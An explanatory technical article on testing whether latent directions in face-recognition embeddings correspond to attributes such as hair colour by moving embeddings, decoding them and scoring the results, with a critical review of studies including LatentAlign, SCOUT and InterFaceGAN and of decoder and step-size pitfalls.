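# Testing whether a latent direction corresponds to a human-recognisable attribute by moving embeddings along it

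## What a latent direction is and what the test is meant to show

A neural network that handles images or text turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding. An embedding with 512 entries is a point in a space of 512 dimensions. Some directions in this space appear to match attributes that people recognise, such as hair colour or age. For example, faces whose embeddings lie further along one direction may have blonder hair. To test this, a researcher can shift a face's embedding along the direction, turn the result back into a picture, and measure whether the hair has become blonder and whether anything else has changed. People who audit face-recognition systems for bias use this test to find out what a group of easily confused faces has in common. Image editors shift embeddings in the same way to add a smile or remove glasses.

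### One face and one attribute

*Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) describes four face-recognition networks, each of which would convert a photograph of a dark-haired woman into 512 numbers. Their developers trained them on photographs labelled only by identity, with no labels for hair colour, so that photographs of the same person land close together and photographs of different people land far apart.

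Embeddings can represent things other than faces. In *SEMASIA*, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) collected embeddings from 1,697 vision models by recording the activations (the numbers the artificial neurons output) in the last layer before the part that produces the model's answer. They say the activations in this layer retain little of the input's geometry but have not yet been reduced to a final label.

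An attribute is a rule that gives each image a value. In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) use blond hair as an example of a yes/no attribute (1 if the picture shows a blond face and 0 otherwise) and age as an example of a continuous one. They concede that "blond" is fuzzy. In practice, the definition often comes from the labels of CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes/no attributes each.

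A latent direction is a unit vector v, a list of numbers with a total length of 1, that someone proposes as standing for an attribute. Moving the woman's embedding e along it means computing

e(α) = e + αv

where α is the traversal strength. With the blond direction, a positive α should lighten her hair and a negative α should darken it. A traversal is the whole series of such moves, together with a record of what changes. Face-recognition embeddings usually have length 1 themselves, so with them the researcher must also keep the moved point at that length.

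People can't read hair colour directly from an embedding's 512 numbers, so the test uses two more models. A decoder turns an embedding back into an image. An attribute classifier then computes a raw score for the image, called the logit, and converts it into the probability that an attribute is present. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the classifier returns 0.05 for "blond hair" on the image decoded from the woman's unmoved embedding, 0.30 after a small move and 0.85 after a larger one. Blond hair is the target attribute, the one the direction is supposed to represent. Her age, her glasses and everything else are off-target attributes, and their probabilities should stay the same. If they change along with the hair, the problem is called entanglement.

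There is some reason to expect a space built for identity to encode hair colour. Leroy and colleagues took CelebA embeddings from five recognition models and compared the distances between faces that share an attribute value with the distances between faces that differ in it. The two sets of distances followed different distributions for a large majority of the 40 attributes. The effects were strongest for attributes that rarely vary within one person, such as being male or bald, and weaker for smiling, which varies often. No attribute split the faces into separate clusters the way identity does, which fits fairly well with the idea that an attribute changes gradually along a direction. *Beyond Identity* (2020) reports that a classifier could accurately predict up to 74 of 113 attributes from face-recognition embeddings, including hair colour and various accessories.

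### Where directions come from

With labels, a researcher can fit a linear classifier that separates blond from non-blond embeddings by a flat boundary, then take the direction perpendicular to that boundary. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) does this for face generators. The other common method is to subtract the mean embedding of the non-blond faces from the mean of the blond ones, which gives a vector pointing from the non-blond group to the blond group. The mean of a single group can also serve as the direction. *Discovering Intersectional Bias via Directional Alignment in Face Recognition Embeddings* (Serna, 2025) uses such means, with unlabelled groups produced by an algorithm.

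Unsupervised methods find directions without starting from a chosen attribute. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the embeddings spread the most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. Plesh, Križaj and colleagues, in *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, combine this analysis with a procedure for blending regions of faces. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, instead trained a set of directions together with a second network, which receives the images from before and after a move and has to identify the move's direction and size. Directions with similar effects are hard to tell apart, so training makes their effects more distinct. The method found a direction that removes the background of a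 picture, which few people would have thought to label. Voynov and Babenko criticise supervised methods for finding only what researchers expect to find.

The drawback is that the directions come as numbered columns of a matrix, and a person has to look at some traversals to name them. Voynov and Babenko had eleven assessors judge whether each direction acted consistently on different starting points and whether it changed a single, easily interpreted factor. This is a sensible check, but people can easily misjudge a direction from a few rows of pictures. Someone who labels a traversal "age" may have missed that the lighting also dimmed. A visible change is also weak evidence by itself, since moves in random directions typically altered several things at once in the same work.

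So when a researcher names a direction that had no name, both the name and the effect need testing. The name of a direction derived from labels needs testing too, though less obviously. Labels correlate with each other, so the direction may reflect several of them, while its name covers only the one the researcher had in mind.

### Spaces with and without a decoder of their own

Much of the early work on latent directions studied generators, networks that produce images from random vectors. A generator is its own decoder, so researchers can move a vector and look at the resulting image. A recognition network only maps photographs to embeddings, so researchers need a separate decoder to see what moving an embedding does.

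Rubab and colleagues tested how well existing image generators can decode face-recognition embeddings. They fitted a linear map from these embeddings to those of CLIP, a general model of images and text, and passed the results to two generators that accept CLIP embeddings. They then compared seven yes/no attributes, such as beard, eyeglasses and hair shade, in the decoded and original pictures. The two agreed on 76 to 83% of the attributes, compared with about 60% for unrelated faces and 83 to 87% when the generators were given genuine CLIP embeddings of the same photographs. Most of the fine detail that identifies a person was lost. On a similarity scale where two photographs of one person score about 0.5, a decoded face and its original scored 0.16 at best. Genuine CLIP embeddings scored hardly better, which suggests that the decoder is responsible for the loss.

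With a decoder like that, roughly one attribute in five differs from the photograph even before the embedding is moved. Comparing faces decoded from moved embeddings with the original photograph would therefore count the decoder's errors as effects of the direction. A traversal needs a different baseline, the image decoded from the unmoved embedding, which is usually called the inversion.

### The test in five steps

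The procedure is close to the one that Serna followed for face recognition:

1. Choose a direction, and write down the target attribute and the off-target attributes to watch.
2. Take a set of embeddings, some of them from a dataset that played no part in finding the direction, and decode them unmoved to obtain the inversions.
3. Move each embedding along the direction at several traversal strengths, with both signs.
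4. Decode every moved embedding.
5. Run the attribute classifier on all the images and plot the average probability of each attribute against traversal strength.

A direction must meet three criteria to pass the test. First, the probability of the target attribute should rise steadily with positive strengths and fall steadily with negative ones. A single jump at the far end would be poor evidence, since a decoder can produce strange faces when its input is far from its training data. Second, off-target attributes should stay close to their values for the inversions. Third, the pattern should hold on data from another source, because a direction computed from one collection of photographs can reflect that collection's lighting or mix of people.

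The criteria lack a baseline. Moving an embedding along a direction might raise the probability of blond hair from 0.05 to 0.40, but that increase would mean little if a null direction, which the researcher built at random or from shuffled labels, raised it to 0.35.

### Reading, changing and using

A traversal along the blond direction directly tests only whether moving the embedding changes the hair in the decoded image. Even if the direction passes, whether a classifier can read blond hair from the embedding and whether the recognition network itself uses hair colour to compare faces are separate questions.

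To test whether an attribute can be read from embeddings, a researcher trains a classifier on them directly, without a decoder. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, did this for gender in the embeddings of ArcFace, a widely used face recognition model. A multilayer network scored 95.8% and a linear classifier 65.1%, where guessing would have scored 50%. They trained both classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another, which may explain part of the linear classifier's weakness, but the multilayer network scored well despite the same change. After they applied a method that erases whatever a linear classifier can use, the linear classifier scored 48.0% and the multilayer network 96.0%. An embedding can therefore carry an attribute that no single direction captures well, so a failed traversal does not show that the attribute is missing.

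Öztürk and colleagues also give a reason why the embeddings contain gender information. Each person in their data has one gender label, so an embedding that identifies the person cannot be independent of gender. For the same reason, it is risky to infer that the network uses gender just because the embedding contains it. Gender would be readable from any sufficiently good identity embedding, whether or not the network computes it as a separate feature.

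Whether a traversal shows that a model uses a direction depends on what happens to the moved vector next. In a generator, the network under study turns the vector into an image, so showing that the image changes is close to showing that the network uses the direction. With a recognition model, a separate decoder, trained by other people on other data, produces the blond hair, and the test never measures the recogniser's decisions about whether two faces match. To show that the recogniser uses hair colour, researchers would have to intervene inside it and measure those decisions.

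Experiments on other kinds of network show that how well an attribute can be read from activations can differ greatly from how much those activations affect the output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, to count simple shapes. They measured how well a linear classifier could read the total count from a single patch. They also transplanted a patch's activations from one image into another and checked whether the predicted count changed to match. In the final layers, the classifier read the count from patches containing a shape with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting those patches' activations did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, the classifier read the count poorly, but the transplants did change the prediction.

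The counterpart of a traversal in a language model is steering, which means adding a direction to the model's internal activations while it writes. The rest of the model processes the changed activations, so no separate decoder is needed. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, at eight points in their training. Linear classifiers could read the target variable almost perfectly at all eight points. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training stage, pushing along the classifiers' direction had no more effect on the answer than pushing along random directions, and in four of the other five it pushed the answer the wrong way. Xun tested only a single addition at a single place, so a more elaborate intervention might still succeed.

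*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a related failure. A language model represented going along with the user and agreeing on the facts in distinct subspaces, but adding one vector could not target either of them separately. This conclusion applies to the place in the model where the vector was added, and finer interventions, such as those on individual attention heads, may do better.

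*Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) made an early attempt to score latent directions, using only their ability to classify existing faces. Following Larsen and colleagues, White built "attribute vectors" for face generators. The smile vector was the mean latent vector of smiling faces minus the mean of unsmiling ones. In CelebA, about 53% of the women smile and about 40% of the men, so the first smile vector also encoded sex, and removing a smile made a face more masculine. White corrected this by duplicating images until the two attributes were balanced. To compare vectors, White took the dot product of each vector with a face's latent code and counted the face as having the attribute if the result exceeded a threshold. Averaged over the 40 CelebA attributes, this gave 86% accuracy with one generative model and 84% with another, close to the 87% of the best purpose-built classifier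 in the comparison. For smiling, which divides the dataset almost evenly, the figures were 87% and 68%. White called classification a surrogate task. The score measures how well a vector sorts existing faces, and even the first smile vector might have scored fairly well, since the photographs used for scoring presumably had the same link between sex and smiling. White judged the change in the decoded faces by eye.

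## A complete test on face-recognition embeddings

Serna (2025), in *Latent Feature Alignment*, ran all five steps of the test on face-recognition embeddings. Serna wanted to find groups of people whom a recogniser confuses with one another, without choosing the groups in advance, and then learn what the people in each group have in common. The March 2026 revision, *Discovering Intersectional Bias via Directional Alignment in Face Recognition Embeddings*, renamed the method LatentAlign and added a second decoder. Moving embeddings along the directions changes the decoded faces in recognisable ways, but some of the results contradict the simple reading, and the study's design makes it hard to tell why.

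### Building a direction from a group of faces

LatentAlign uses no attribute labels, only labels for who is in each photograph. It starts with a small seed group of embeddings and adds faces one at a time:

1. Average the embeddings in the group, counting each person equally. The result is the group's latent direction.
2. Among the faces outside the group, find the one whose embedding is best aligned with this direction.
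3. If its alignment reaches a set threshold, add it to the group and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

The average in step 1 is

v = (1/C) Σ e_j / c_j

where C is the number of people in the group, e_j is the embedding of photograph j, and c_j is the number of photographs in the group that show the same person as photograph j. If the group holds three photographs of one woman and one of another, each of the three gets a third of the fourth one's weight. Without this correction, a celebrity with thirty photographs would pull the direction towards her own face.

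Alignment is the cosine of the angle between an embedding and v, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A higher threshold gives smaller, tighter groups. With ArcFace embeddings of CelebA, a threshold of 0.42 gave groups of about 50 images on average, and 0.38 gave about 200.

To get seeds, Serna linked every two embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.5 and used each connected cluster as a seed. Two photographs of the same person often have a similarity of only about 0.5, so many of these clusters probably show a single person. This is a drawback for finding a direction that matches a nameable attribute, because seeds that showed one person grew into groups of lookalikes. In contrast, a seed of four photographs of different Asian women in tennis caps grew into a larger group of people in tennis caps. In a later check, random seeds led to groups with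 similar error rates and similarly consistent attributes, so the overall findings don't depend much on how the seeds were chosen.

Serna then counted how many attributes differ, on average, between two faces in the same group. For groups of about 100 CelebA images with ArcFace embeddings, 6.4 of the 40 attributes differed, compared with 7.7 for groups made by k-means, a standard clustering method. K-means did slightly better in only one of twelve combinations of recogniser and group size. So the members of a group resemble each other, but that doesn't establish what the direction itself represents. Serna used traversals to investigate that.

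### Moving and decoding the faces

The directions came from RFW (Racial Faces in the Wild), a set of about 40,000 photographs divided into African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian subsets. Serna picked four groups that LatentAlign had found in it. Group A consists of white blonde women, group B of young Indian women, group C of Indian men with turbans, and group D of Chinese men with moustaches in black-and-white photographs. Each direction therefore represents several attributes, including, for group D, the photographs being black and white, which is not an attribute of the person.

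For the positive half of the test, Serna moved 1,000 random CelebA faces towards a group's direction. For the negative half, Serna moved 100 RFW faces that already had the group's attributes away from that direction. The moves followed the surface of the sphere on which ArcFace embeddings lie, and in the published pictures they usually covered about half the angle between the face and the direction. Serna then scored the decoded faces with an attribute classifier that Serna had trained on CelebA.

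The two decoders differ in their base models, training and inputs. Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues (2024) built *Arc2Face* by retraining Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general text-to-image model, to draw a face from an ArcFace embedding alone. They put the embedding in place of one word in a fixed prompt and trained on about 21 million enlarged photographs of a million people. Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built *InfiniteYou* on a newer model, FLUX.1-dev. They left it unchanged and trained a side network that feeds identity information into its layers. InfiniteYou also follows a text prompt, so a researcher has to keep the prompt the same at every traversal strength. Serna's revision attributes each base model to the wrong decoder. This error doesn't affect the curves, but it would mislead anyone trying to explain a difference between the decoders by their base models.

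The decoders also expect embeddings from different recognisers. Arc2Face takes them from a version of ArcFace with a 100-layer network, and InfiniteYou from a smaller network, IR-SE50. The numbers in one embedding space have no meaning in the other, so switching decoders also requires switching recognisers and recomputing the direction. If both decoders show blonder hair, the effect doesn't depend on the quirks of one decoder. If they disagree, the difference could equally come from the decoder or the embedding space.

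### What the curves show

Serna plotted the classifier's probabilities for group A. According to the summary of the results, Blond Hair, Young, Female and White changed monotonically (only rising or only falling) with traversal strength, while Wearing Hat and Fully Visible Forehead stayed stable. CelebA's standard labels include neither White nor Fully Visible Forehead, so the scores for those two presumably rely on labels from another source. The pictures for the other groups show similar changes, with turbans and moustaches appearing on faces that had none. Directions from one dataset also changed faces from another, which supports the method, although both decoders were trained on data that included CelebA photographs.

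The detailed results fit the summary less well. With Arc2Face, the probability of Young rose whether Serna moved faces towards group A or away from it, so it did not change monotonically. The probability of Female rose with positive strengths but stayed flat with negative ones. Of the four attributes, only Blond Hair and White had no reported exception.

The pictures show a related asymmetry. Moving men's embeddings along the directions of the two female groups produced women's faces, but moving women's embeddings along the directions of the two male groups did not produce men's faces. If sex varied along one straight axis, with the female groups towards one end and the male groups towards the other, both moves should have worked. Moving group D's embeddings away from the group's direction removed the moustache from some faces but not others, which Serna attributes to image quality and the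 person's identity.

Serna can't definitively explain the anomalies but suggests three possible causes. The embedding space may have a non-linear structure, so moving in one fixed direction soon leaves the path along which age or sex varies. The representation may be "underfitted", meaning it captures some attributes too poorly for any direction to express them. Or the attributes may be entangled.

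Some independent evidence supports the first of these. Plesh and colleagues averaged the embeddings of laboratory photographs at five head angles, from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right, and mapped the distances between the averages. In all three recognition networks they studied, the five points formed a horseshoe rather than a line. When they fitted a single direction to head angle by linear regression, moving along it turned the head as intended in only one of the three networks. Age and sex may not behave like head angle, but this shows that an attribute can vary smoothly in an embedding space without having one direction that works everywhere.

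The decoder is another possible cause of the V-shaped curve. Serna remarks that moving an embedding arbitrarily produces a meaningless or generic face. If Arc2Face's generic face looks young, Young could rise whichever way the embedding moves, and the curve would have little to do with group A.

### Weak points in the design

The two halves of each curve start from different people. Suppose, with invented figures, that the random CelebA faces start at 0.15 for Blond Hair and rise to 0.70 as they move towards group A, while the RFW blondes start at 0.90 and fall to 0.40 as they move away. Each half changes in the expected direction, but the blondes still score higher after the largest negative move (0.40) than the random faces do before any move (0.15). The halves therefore don't join into one rising curve, and "monotonic" can only describe each half separately.

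The halves also differ in step length. The traversal strength is a fraction of the angle between the face and the direction, and faces that resemble the group start closer to the direction, so a strength of 0.5 moves them less than it moves a random face. There may also be a ceiling effect. If the classifier gives the faces in the negative half a probability of being female close to 1, its logit could fall noticeably while the probability hardly changes. Moving the same faces both ways would remove the differences in population and step length.

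A more basic problem is that LatentAlign's direction is the average face of one group rather than the difference between two groups. Moving a man's embedding along group A's direction therefore mixes in everything that group A's members share, including whatever all faces have in common and possibly the lighting. Subtracting the average of a comparison group would cancel what the two groups share, and Plesh and colleagues did this for pose, lighting and facial expression.

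The choice matters most for negative strengths. Moving against a smile-minus-neutral direction leads from smiling faces towards neutral ones, whereas moving away from the average young, white, blonde woman only leads to faces that resemble her less, which can still be female. This could explain the flat curve for Female even if the embedding space has no curvature.

Contrasts require researchers to supply a comparison group, whereas LatentAlign does not. Plesh and colleagues needed photographs with a neutral version of each attribute, which they note rules out many collections of everyday pictures. They used a laboratory dataset of 337 people.

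Plesh and colleagues also had a way to isolate an attribute without labels. They pasted the noses, eyes or lower faces from some photographs into others, so that the pictures differed in only one region, and looked for the directions along which the embeddings varied most. For noses, the three main directions seemed to change the length, the prominence of the bridge and the width. The separation was weakest for the ArcFace network. But they judged these results by eye and showed those for the face regions on only one test photograph, so their evidence about what a direction does is weaker than Serna's, even though their directions should in principle be less mixed with other attributes.

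Finally, Serna reports no curve for a random direction. The remark about generic faces is the closest substitute, but a generic face still has an apparent age and sex, so random moves might also have raised Young and Female. This is probably less of a concern for Blond Hair, since there is less reason to expect a generic face to be blond.

### A more controlled version

Todorov, Rot and colleagues addressed several of these problems in *SCOUT* (2026), although they were building an editing tool, not auditing a recogniser. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each embedding as a combination of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Their dictionary had 8,192 vectors, and a typical face used about 32 of them. Each vector is a candidate latent direction.

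To find the direction for an attribute such as baldness, they had CLIP score a large set of photographs against written descriptions. They took the 1,024 highest-scoring and 1,024 lowest-scoring photographs and ranked the dictionary vectors by how much more often each was active in the high-scoring set. They kept a vector only if at least 80% of the photographs that activated it most strongly counted as bald. Unlike a group mean, a direction chosen this way has to distinguish faces with the attribute from faces without it.

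Todorov and colleagues then moved embeddings along the chosen direction, decoded them and measured how far the score for baldness rose above the score for the inversion. A traversal strength of 0.4 raised this margin by 0.28 to 0.53 on average over 100 faces, depending on which of four recognisers produced the embeddings. They used one set of descriptions to select the direction and another to score the decoded faces, so a direction couldn't pass just by matching the wording used to select it. However, they used CLIP for both steps, so any confusion in CLIP between baldness and, say, age would affect both.

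Their comparison of decoders is cleaner than Serna's. They gave the same moved embeddings, from a single recogniser, to Arc2Face and to the older Deep Face Decoder, which Plesh and colleagues had also used. Average scores rose with both decoders for all four attributes (smiling, overweight, grey beard and sunglasses), but the size of the effect could differ greatly. On one face, the same move raised the smiling score by 0.32 with one decoder and by 0.94 with the other. So the direction of the change seems to come from the embedding, while its size depends heavily on the decoder. A steep curve from a single decoder is therefore weak evidence of a strong direction.

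Todorov and colleagues also do not assume that a negative traversal produces the opposite of an attribute. This seems right, given Serna's curves for Young and Female. Neither a dictionary vector that signals the presence of sunglasses nor a group's average face necessarily has a meaningful opposite.

In SCOUT, Todorov and colleagues measured the target attribute and the similarity between the moved and original embeddings, but unlike Serna, they didn't track off-target attributes. They compared their edits with those of two image-editing methods, but not with moves along random directions.

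### What the recogniser itself gets wrong

Serna has a separate line of evidence that needs no decoder. The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people whom a recogniser would accept as the same person. Serna measured it within each group, counting a similarity above 0.2 as a match, and compared LatentAlign's groups with groups chosen by attribute labels. Five models that can describe images had supplied the labels by majority vote. These are the results for ArcFace:

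| Group | False match rate, LatentAlign group | False match rate, labelled group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: white blonde women | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.3 |
| B: young Indian women | 18.0% | 5.2% | 3.5 |
| C: Indian men with turbans | 21.5% | 15.2% | 1.4 |
| D: Chinese men with moustaches, black-and-white photographs | 31.8% | 14.5% | 2.2 |

In a random sample of faces, the false match rate was 0.57%. Across all four recognisers Serna tested, LatentAlign's groups had false match rates 1.3 to 4.4 times those of the corresponding labelled groups.

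ArcFace would accept nearly a third of the pairs of different men in group D as the same man, and such errors matter to the people concerned. But some of the increase arises because LatentAlign selects faces that lie close to a common direction, and such faces tend to lie close to one another. If two faces each have an alignment of 0.5, the shared direction alone contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to their similarity, which is already above the threshold for a match. The labelled groups were not selected this way, so the comparison favours LatentAlign. It shows that the method is good at finding people whom the recogniser confuses, but not that blond hair, turbans or moustaches cause the confusion.

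The labels also couldn't capture everything that united a group. They had no category for black-and-white photographs, so the labelled version of group D includes colour pictures too. Some of the extra false matches in LatentAlign's version may come from the lack of colour in its photographs. Serna acknowledges that the method cannot separate attributes of the person from lighting, pose or resolution, because it uses only existing photographs.

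The decoded pictures can't show whether the recogniser uses hair colour, because the blond hair in them comes from the decoder. If the recogniser responds only to certain face shapes, and people with those shapes are often blond in the decoder's training data, the decoder would draw blond hair when the embedding moves towards those shapes. The picture would look the same if the recogniser did use hair colour.

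Todorov and colleagues checked how their edits affected matching, which is closer to what is needed. They moved one embedding in each pair along every dictionary vector in turn, at a strength of 1, and counted how often the recogniser then failed to match two photographs of the same person. The failure rate was between 0.20% and 0.33% before the moves and never exceeded 0.73% afterwards. However, a move of that length in almost any direction leaves the embedding with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.7 to its original position, so most pairs would still match whatever the direction stood for. The low failure rate is therefore weak evidence that the recogniser relies little on these attributes.

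A better approach is to change the photograph and see what the recogniser does. Leroy and colleagues used an image generator with separate controls for pose, age, hair colour, lighting and expression to make more than 120,000 pictures in which one attribute varied while the person stayed the same. For each picture they worked out which way the embedding moves when the attribute changes slightly. They then compared this movement with the movements of nearby embeddings of the same person, using a score that they call invariance energy:

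energy = average of (1 − cosine of the angle between two movements)

The energy is 0 if all the neighbours move the same way, 1 if their movements are at right angles on average, and 2 at most. A latent direction requires a low value, at least locally, because one direction must describe the attribute's effect on many embeddings. A high value suggests that the recogniser has learned to be insensitive to the attribute, so that changing it moves the embeddings only slightly and in inconsistent directions.

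For FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace, the energy was lowest for attributes such as head angle and age and highest for contrast and lighting. Leroy and colleagues tested the measure by training ArcFace and AdaFace further on synthetic pictures of 10,000 people in which only one attribute varied, which taught the networks to ignore that attribute. Each attribute's energy rose most when the training had targeted that attribute. Traversal studies usually lack a check like this, in which the researchers know beforehand what the result should be.

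Leroy and colleagues rescale every movement to the same length, so a tiny but consistent shift gets as low an energy as a large one. The energy can show that changing someone's age moves the embedding in a consistent direction, but not whether the move is large enough to turn a match into a non-match.

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, generated synthetic faces with chosen attributes, had human annotators verify them, and used the pictures to estimate how the attributes affect a recogniser's errors. For group A, a similar experiment would change only the hair colour in pictures of different women and check whether the recogniser then mistakes more of them for the same person.

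## How far to move, and what the decoder adds

A traversal curve depends partly on how far the researcher moves the embedding and which decoder turns it back into a face, and neither choice has anything to do with the attribute. A long step may move the embedding into a region where no real face's embedding lies. The decoder will usually still produce a plausible face, and the classifier will score that face.

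### Straight steps and steps along a sphere

In a generator's latent space, a researcher can simply add a multiple of the direction. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, write the step as

z + αn

where z is the random vector from which the generator makes a face, n is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary between, say, faces with and without glasses, and α is the traversal strength. They assume that the attribute's score is proportional to n·z, the signed distance of z from the boundary. If so, each unit of α changes the score by the same amount.

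Face-recognition embeddings have length 1, and adding a vector changes the length. Serna therefore used spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, which follows the shortest arc on the sphere from the face's embedding e to the direction v:

slerp(e, v; t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] e + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] v

Here θ is the angle between e and v, and t is the fraction of that angle the move covers. At t = 0 the embedding stays where it is, and at t = 1 it coincides with v. The definition covers only t from 0 to 1. To remove attributes, Serna used t = −0.5, which extends the arc backwards past e. The formula still returns a vector of length 1, but it no longer lies between e and v.

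Suppose a face's embedding has a cosine of 0.2 with the direction, which is an angle of 78.5°. Moving it with t = 0.5 halves the angle to 39.2° and raises the cosine to 0.77. Moving it with t = −0.5 increases the angle to 117.7° and lowers the cosine to −0.46. The last column below adds a second person, whose embedding starts at right angles to the first and also has a cosine of 0.2 with the direction.

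| t | Cosine with the direction | Cosine with the original face | Cosine between the two people after the same move |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.46 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| −0.25 | −0.14 | 0.94 | −0.02 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Taking a straight step by adding αv to the embedding, then rescaling the result to length 1, follows the same arc as slerp, and α = 1 lands exactly halfway along it whatever the angle between the embedding and v. The main difference is that slerp makes the steps even. Serna preferred slerp partly because straight steps can require tuning the strength by hand for each embedding and direction, but slerp needed some tuning too. For the published pictures of added attributes, Serna adjusted t between 0.45 and 0.5, and in a few cases down to 0.4, so that the faces looked plausible.

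### When a step is too long

Shen and colleagues calculated how far from the boundary a generator's training vectors are likely to lie. PGGAN, one of the face generators they studied, is trained to make faces from vectors z whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For any unit vector n, the distance n·z therefore also follows a standard normal distribution and usually lies between −2 and 2. With 512 entries, the chance of a distance greater than 5 on either side is less than one in a million, so the generator is trained on almost no vectors that far out.

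Checking the vector's length would not reveal the problem. Vectors of this kind are about 22.6 long, and a step of 5 at right angles to one increases its length only to about 23.2.

The pictures show what Shen and colleagues call the distance effect. Changing a face's apparent sex worked well near the boundary. Further out, the face no longer looked like the same person, and very long steps led towards a single extreme example.

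If embeddings were spread evenly over a sphere in 512 dimensions, their cosines with any fixed direction would average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. A cosine of −0.46 would be more than ten standard deviations below the average. Real face embeddings are less evenly spread, so this is only a rough guide, but a half-step backwards probably leaves the region where faces lie.

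A half-step forwards may also overshoot. Serna's directions are averages over many people. If two members of a large group typically have a cosine of 0.2, a typical member has a cosine of only about √0.2, or 0.45, with the group's average. An embedding moved to a cosine of 0.77 would then show the group's shared features more strongly than most of its members do.

The same move is small when measured by cosine similarity. The moved embedding has a cosine of 0.77 with the original, while two photographs of one person often reach only about 0.5. A traversal changes the embedding along a single direction, whereas ordinary differences between photographs are spread over many.

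After a half-step forwards, the embeddings of two unrelated people have a cosine of 0.58 (last column of the table), so the recogniser would easily accept them as the same person. All the embeddings have moved into one small region around v, so a curve averaged over 1,000 faces reflects far fewer than 1,000 independent results. For example, if the decoder happens to draw blond hair in that region, nearly all the faces will turn blond.

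Moving an embedding outside the familiar region can still give good results. PGGAN produced convincing profile views and many faces with glasses, although its training photographs contained few of either. StyleGAN, another face generator, first converts its random vector into a second latent space, and long moves in that space disturbed the rest of the face less. Shen and colleagues used a recogniser to score how much each edit changed the person's identity, from 0 to 1. Changing apparent sex scored 0.61 in PGGAN and 0.40 in StyleGAN's second space, while changing the smile scored 0.24 and 0.21. Some loss of identity is legitimate when changing apparent sex, because it affects who someone appears to be more than a smile does.

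A direction can also produce a consistent change that means nothing. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) adapted Voynov and Babenko's method to diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step. In this method, a second network has to identify each move from the images. On handwritten digits, a penalty on large pixel changes did not keep the results meaningful. The directions turned every digit into some fixed pattern, which made the moves easy for the second network to identify. The researchers had to add another network that penalised unrealistic images.

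### What the embedding leaves open

A recogniser places photographs of one person close together, so many pictures with different poses, lighting and backgrounds fit nearly the same embedding, and the decoder must produce only one of them. *Controllable Inversion of Black-Box Face Recognition Models via Diffusion* (Kansy, Raël and colleagues, 2023) presents a decoder in which a random seed determines these details, so one embedding can yield many pictures of what looks like the same person.

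Using the same seed for the inversion and all the moved versions prevents seed differences from affecting the curve. Repeating the traversal with several seeds also helps to show which attributes the embedding doesn't determine. If an unmoved embedding gives blond hair with half the seeds and brown hair with the rest, it doesn't determine hair colour. But getting the same colour with every seed doesn't prove that the embedding determines it, because a decoder can add the same unsupported detail each time.

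Those choices come from the decoder's training data, and hair is a good example. Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues first trained Arc2Face on photographs cropped tightly around the face. To get complete faces, they then trained it further on FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, which have looser framing. Arc2Face probably learned much of what it draws around a face, including long hair, from those two collections.

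Kansy and colleagues acknowledge that their own decoder can similarly add make-up or clothing associated with a demographic group. A direction that altered only face shape could therefore raise the classifier's score for make-up.

Their decoder also makes it possible to see what happens when the embedding contributes nothing. In 10% of training cases they replaced the embedding with zeros, so the network also learned to draw faces in general. When it decodes a face, it makes one prediction with the embedding and one with zeros, and combines them:

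prediction = P₀ + s(Pₑ − P₀)

where Pₑ is the prediction with the embedding, P₀ is the prediction with zeros, and s is the guidance scale, normally 2. Higher values made the faces resemble the intended person more closely, but reduced the variety of expressions and increased contrast and saturation. The scale probably also affects how steep a traversal curve looks, so it has to stay the same throughout a test.

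Decoding an all-zero embedding a few hundred times and running the attribute classifier on the results would show how often the attribute appears in the decoder's typical faces. Suppose (with invented figures) that 30% of these faces have blond hair, compared with 5% of the inversions. If an embedding gradually lost its influence as it moved, the classifier's probability would rise steadily from 0.05 towards 0.30, even if the direction had nothing to do with hair. This drift would be recognisable because the probability would rise for both positive and negative strengths and level off near 0.30. Serna's remark about generic faces suggests that such drift occurs, but Serna does not measure it.

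### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain data

Attempts to reconstruct pictures from the brain activity of people looking at them provide the clearest evidence of how much a decoder can add. As in a traversal test, one model produces a list of features and a generator turns them into a picture. The experimenters know which picture the person saw, so they can tell when the output is wrong.

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, examined two such systems that used text-to-image generators. For one system, they shuffled the brain measurements across the test pictures, separately for each small volume of brain tissue, which should have destroyed all information about what the person had seen. Then, as in the original study, they generated five images for each test picture and kept the one most similar to it. Some of the selected images were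 still convincing. They show examples but no success rate, so it isn't clear how often this happened.

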